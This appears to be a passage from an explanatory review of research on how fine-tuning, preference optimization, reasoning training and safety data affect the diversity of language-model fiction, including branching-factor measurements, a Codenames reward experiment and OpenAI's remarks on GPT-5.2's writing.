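Other researchers have tested stories from checkpoints between the stages. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways a text could plausibly continue at each point. Their *branching factor* comes from the entropy of the next-token distribution. If $\bar H$ is its average over a text, in bits, then

$$B = 2^{\bar H}$$

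A model with a branching factor of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as one that chooses evenly among four tokens.

In one openly released series of checkpoints, the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT. It then fell to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used preference data. The choices multiply with each token, so a branching factor of 4.05 gives about 1.2 million ten-token continuations, 2.35 gives 5,100 and 2.17 gives 2,300. Preference optimization therefore more than halved the number left after SFT, even though it lowered the branching factor only slightly.

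In OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in the model with 7 billion weights (42.3% versus 20.5%), but less in the model with 13 billion (14.9% versus 25.6%). *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the smaller model with a different measure of diversity, based on the probability a model assigns to each new answer given the earlier ones. Diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. All three comparisons were preregistered and statistically significant.

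How developers collect preferences also seems to matter. Yang and colleagues found that an iterative form of DPO, which keeps collecting judgments on the updated model's own answers, preserved more of the branching factor than ordinary DPO. They treat this as a case study because the data and settings also vary between training recipes.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared models with human authors. They cut off published stories partway through and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight OLMo model continue them. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, they measured how much writing style varied from story to story, with the human authors' variation set to 1:

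| Checkpoint | Variation in style |
|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 |

SFT removed far more variation than DPO, but most of what it removed was variation that the human stories also lacked. DPO then reduced variation from slightly below the human level to about half of it. Among five continuations of the same story, variation fell to 83% of the base model's after SFT and to around 40% after DPO, and reinforcement learning changed it little. The effect of SFT is also harder to interpret because the base model received only the story's opening, while later checkpoints also received an instruction in a chat format.

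Li and colleagues consider whether post-training might simply act like a good editor. They reject this partly because the final model's emotional tone is, they write, farther from the human stories than the base model's was. Their own percentages do not support this:

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
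| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The final model is closer than the base model to the human authors on conflict and on surprise or curiosity, and just as far from them on neutral sentences. Its stories err toward blandness, while the base model's err toward melodrama. The study did not test whether readers find the final model's stories worse.

An earlier OLMo model gave a different result. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) found that SFT hardly changed the diversity of its stories, while DPO made the grammar less varied and the vocabulary more varied. The difference from the later OLMo models may be due to the training data, since this model had older SFT and preference datasets. The measure also differs. The paper collected one story per prompt and compared stories across prompts, so a model that wrote the same story every time it saw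 a given prompt could still score well if it wrote different stories for different prompts.

These studies make general preference optimization a plausible cause of reduced creativity, since DPO usually narrows some aspect of a model's stories. They also suggest that SFT, which people seldom mention as a cause, may narrow a model's writing by teaching it to answer like an assistant, even if none of the examples concern safety or reasoning. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a base model's branching factor dropped quickly after a smaller post-trained model supplied a few single words where the base model was unsure. The base model's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to write in that narrower way.

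### Why rewarding correct answers could favor common ones

We can learn little about reasoning training from most of these experiments. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that reasoning training can reduce variety even among correct solutions.

Their model describes one problem with many possible written solutions. The language model produces solution $i$ with probability $p_i$, and training gives that solution a score $\phi_i$. If $\bar\phi$ is the average score, the probabilities change according to

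$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i(\phi_i - \bar\phi)$$

Solutions with above-average scores become more common. For any two solutions $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \phi_a - \phi_b$$

If both solutions are correct and get equal scores, their ratio stays the same. So whether a training method preserves variety depends on whether it gives equal scores to equally correct solutions.

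STaR, an early method of reasoning training, does not. It samples solutions from the model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. If $\rho$ is the total probability of a correct solution, the difference in scores between two correct solutions is

$$\phi_a - \phi_b = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}$$

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with algebra 30% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Then $\rho$ is 0.4 and the difference is 0.5, so algebra's three-to-one lead grows until the diagram method has almost vanished. This happens even though the reward never favored algebra, because algebra appeared more often in the examples that the model produced for its own training.

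The result for GRPO, the more common method, changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, correct solutions get equal scores, so algebra and diagrams would keep their three-to-one ratio and end up at 75% and 25%. But each update uses a limited sample of answers, so a rare method can disappear by chance over many updates. In the conference version, Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that GRPO favors the more common correct solution even without this chance effect.

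A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each solution has its own adjustable number $\theta_i$, with $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. Following the gradient of GRPO's normalized reward then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (p_a - p_b)\,\frac{1-\rho}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the geometry example this is about 0.24, roughly half the rate for STaR. The cause is the same, because the model samples the common solution more often and so reinforces it more often. This effect fades as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

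The analysis of DPO also changed, from pulling preferred solutions toward equal probability in the preprint to pulling them back toward their ratio in the reference model in the conference version. Under both versions, DPO should preserve more variety than STaR, which seems to conflict with the story experiments. But the theory compares equally acceptable solutions, while real preference data usually ranks one story above another, so DPO can shift probability toward whatever style the judges like.

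The argument needs several assumptions:

- The number of possible solutions is finite, and each keeps some probability.
- Training can raise or lower the probability of one solution independently of the others. In a real network, solutions share the same weights.
- All correct solutions earn the same reward, and wrong ones earn less.
- Training includes little or no reward for variety.

Luyten and van der Schaar also limit their theorem to STaR, GRPO and DPO. A bigger limitation for creative writing is that the theory treats every prompt separately. It predicts that a model trained on geometry will find fewer ways to solve geometry problems, but not how varied that model's stories will be. The Olmo 3 results fit this distinction. The RL-Zero model with longer training on code produced less variety among its correct programs, while all the RL-Zero models wrote stories about as varied as the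 base model's.

The proposed remedy adds a bonus for variety to the reward:

$$\alpha H - \beta \sum_{i,j} k(i,j)\,p_i\,p_j$$

$H$ is the entropy of the solutions, and $k(i,j)$ measures how similar two solutions are. Entropy alone would reward two wordings of the algebra solution as much as an algebra solution and a diagram. It would also help preserve wrong solutions. The second term penalizes similar solutions, and Luyten and van der Schaar suggest applying it only to correct ones so that the model isn't rewarded for varied wrong solutions. Under their assumptions, training then settles on one stable mixture of solutions. If they are right, developers could keep using reinforcement learning and avoid the loss of variety by changing the reward.

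Models can also learn to reason by imitation. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with Llama 3 Instruct models, which answer directly. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every text length checked. But the two groups differed in all their post-training, and the comparison used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Having few plausible continuations is often desirable on such questions, and the result doesn't tell us much about fiction.

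### A word game as the reward

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to try to make models *more* creative. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game in which one player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess them. A good clue connects several target words without suggesting any of the non-target words.

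The models practiced both roles. When a model gave a clue, a fixed copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the guessing. If $T$ is the set of target words, $N$ the other words on the board and $G$ the guesses, the reward was

$$r = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G \setminus (T \cup N)|}{|G|}$$

The last term penalizes guesses that are not on the board. If there are four targets and three other words, and the partner guesses three targets and one other word, the reward is $\frac34 - \frac13$, or about 0.42. A program can check the game's outcome, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem, so nobody has to judge whether a clue is creative.

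After 230 training steps, the model with 8 billion weights had improved on eight of ten creativity benchmarks but was slightly worse at reasoning. Deshpande and colleagues describe the gains as modest but consistent. The models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights became better at reasoning and less creative.

The 8-billion-weight result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards must reduce creativity. It does not contradict Luyten and van der Schaar, because a model can become more original on new tasks while finding fewer different clues for a given board. But the evidence is not strong, because if each benchmark score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of ten would have risen about 5% of the time.

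The choice of reward can't be all that decides whether creativity rises or falls, because all three models had the same reward. Model size, or something else that differs between the models, must matter too. Isolating the reward's effect would require training another copy of the 8-billion-weight model on mathematics for the same number of steps. The training also used a version of reinforcement learning that gives improbable words more room to become probable, which might protect variety whatever the task.

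### The missing experiment on safety data

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only a model's safety training and then measures its creative writing. The belief that safety data makes stories worse rests mainly on comparisons where many other things also changed.

Guo and colleagues provide some of the closest evidence, though it concerns pretraining data. They found that Qwen2.5, whose developers filtered their data only for quality, wrote more diverse stories than Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo, whose developers also filtered for privacy and safety. Removing violent or sexual text could plausibly narrow a model's fiction, but this comparison can't isolate that effect because the models come from four organizations and differ in nearly everything else, including the amount of text they learned from. It also doesn't test the effect of teaching a model to refuse requests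 after pretraining.

The Tülu 3 ablation changed only the safety data, and the general chat score stayed the same, but the tests didn't cover creative writing or output diversity. Amazon's Rufus-Air improved at creative writing during a training stage that rewarded harmlessness, but that stage also rewarded general quality.

An experiment on safety data alone would take fairly little work, because the Tülu 3 recipe is public. Researchers could repeat that ablation with several seeds, replacing the safety data with ordinary examples, then give both versions West and Potts's games and a set of story prompts. Models have no reason to refuse to play rock-paper-scissors, so any difference in game scores would reflect predictability rather than refusals.

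The story prompts should include both gentle subjects, such as gardening, and dark ones, such as murder and war. If safety training made only the dark stories worse, the likely cause would be increased caution about those subjects. If the gentle stories got similarly worse, that would suggest a broader effect on the model's writing.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.2

At a meeting with developers on January 26, 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy". Altman said the company had "screwed that up", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). He explained the decline by saying that OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Altman hoped that later GPT-5 models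 would write much better than GPT-4.5, the older model that users had compared with GPT-5.2.

Altman was in a position to know the company's priorities, and admitting a fault in a current product makes the statement more credible. But he was describing where OpenAI put its effort, not the results of an experiment, and "we prioritized reasoning" can mean at least two things. Reasoning training may have made the writing worse, or the company may have put too little time and data into writing, in which case reasoning training did no direct harm. GPT-4.5 was also an unusually large model, so size may have contributed.

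The preprint *When Better Means Less* attributed creative losses in OpenAI's newer models, including gpt-5.2-chat, to alignment. Altman gave a different reason for a weakness in the same generation of models, but he was asked about clumsy prose, not missing original content.

OpenAI could test Altman's account by retraining GPT-5.2 with more and better writing data while keeping its coding and reasoning training the same. If the prose recovered, that would show that strong reasoning training and good writing can coexist in one model. The company would also need a version without reasoning training to find out whether that training had made the writing worse.
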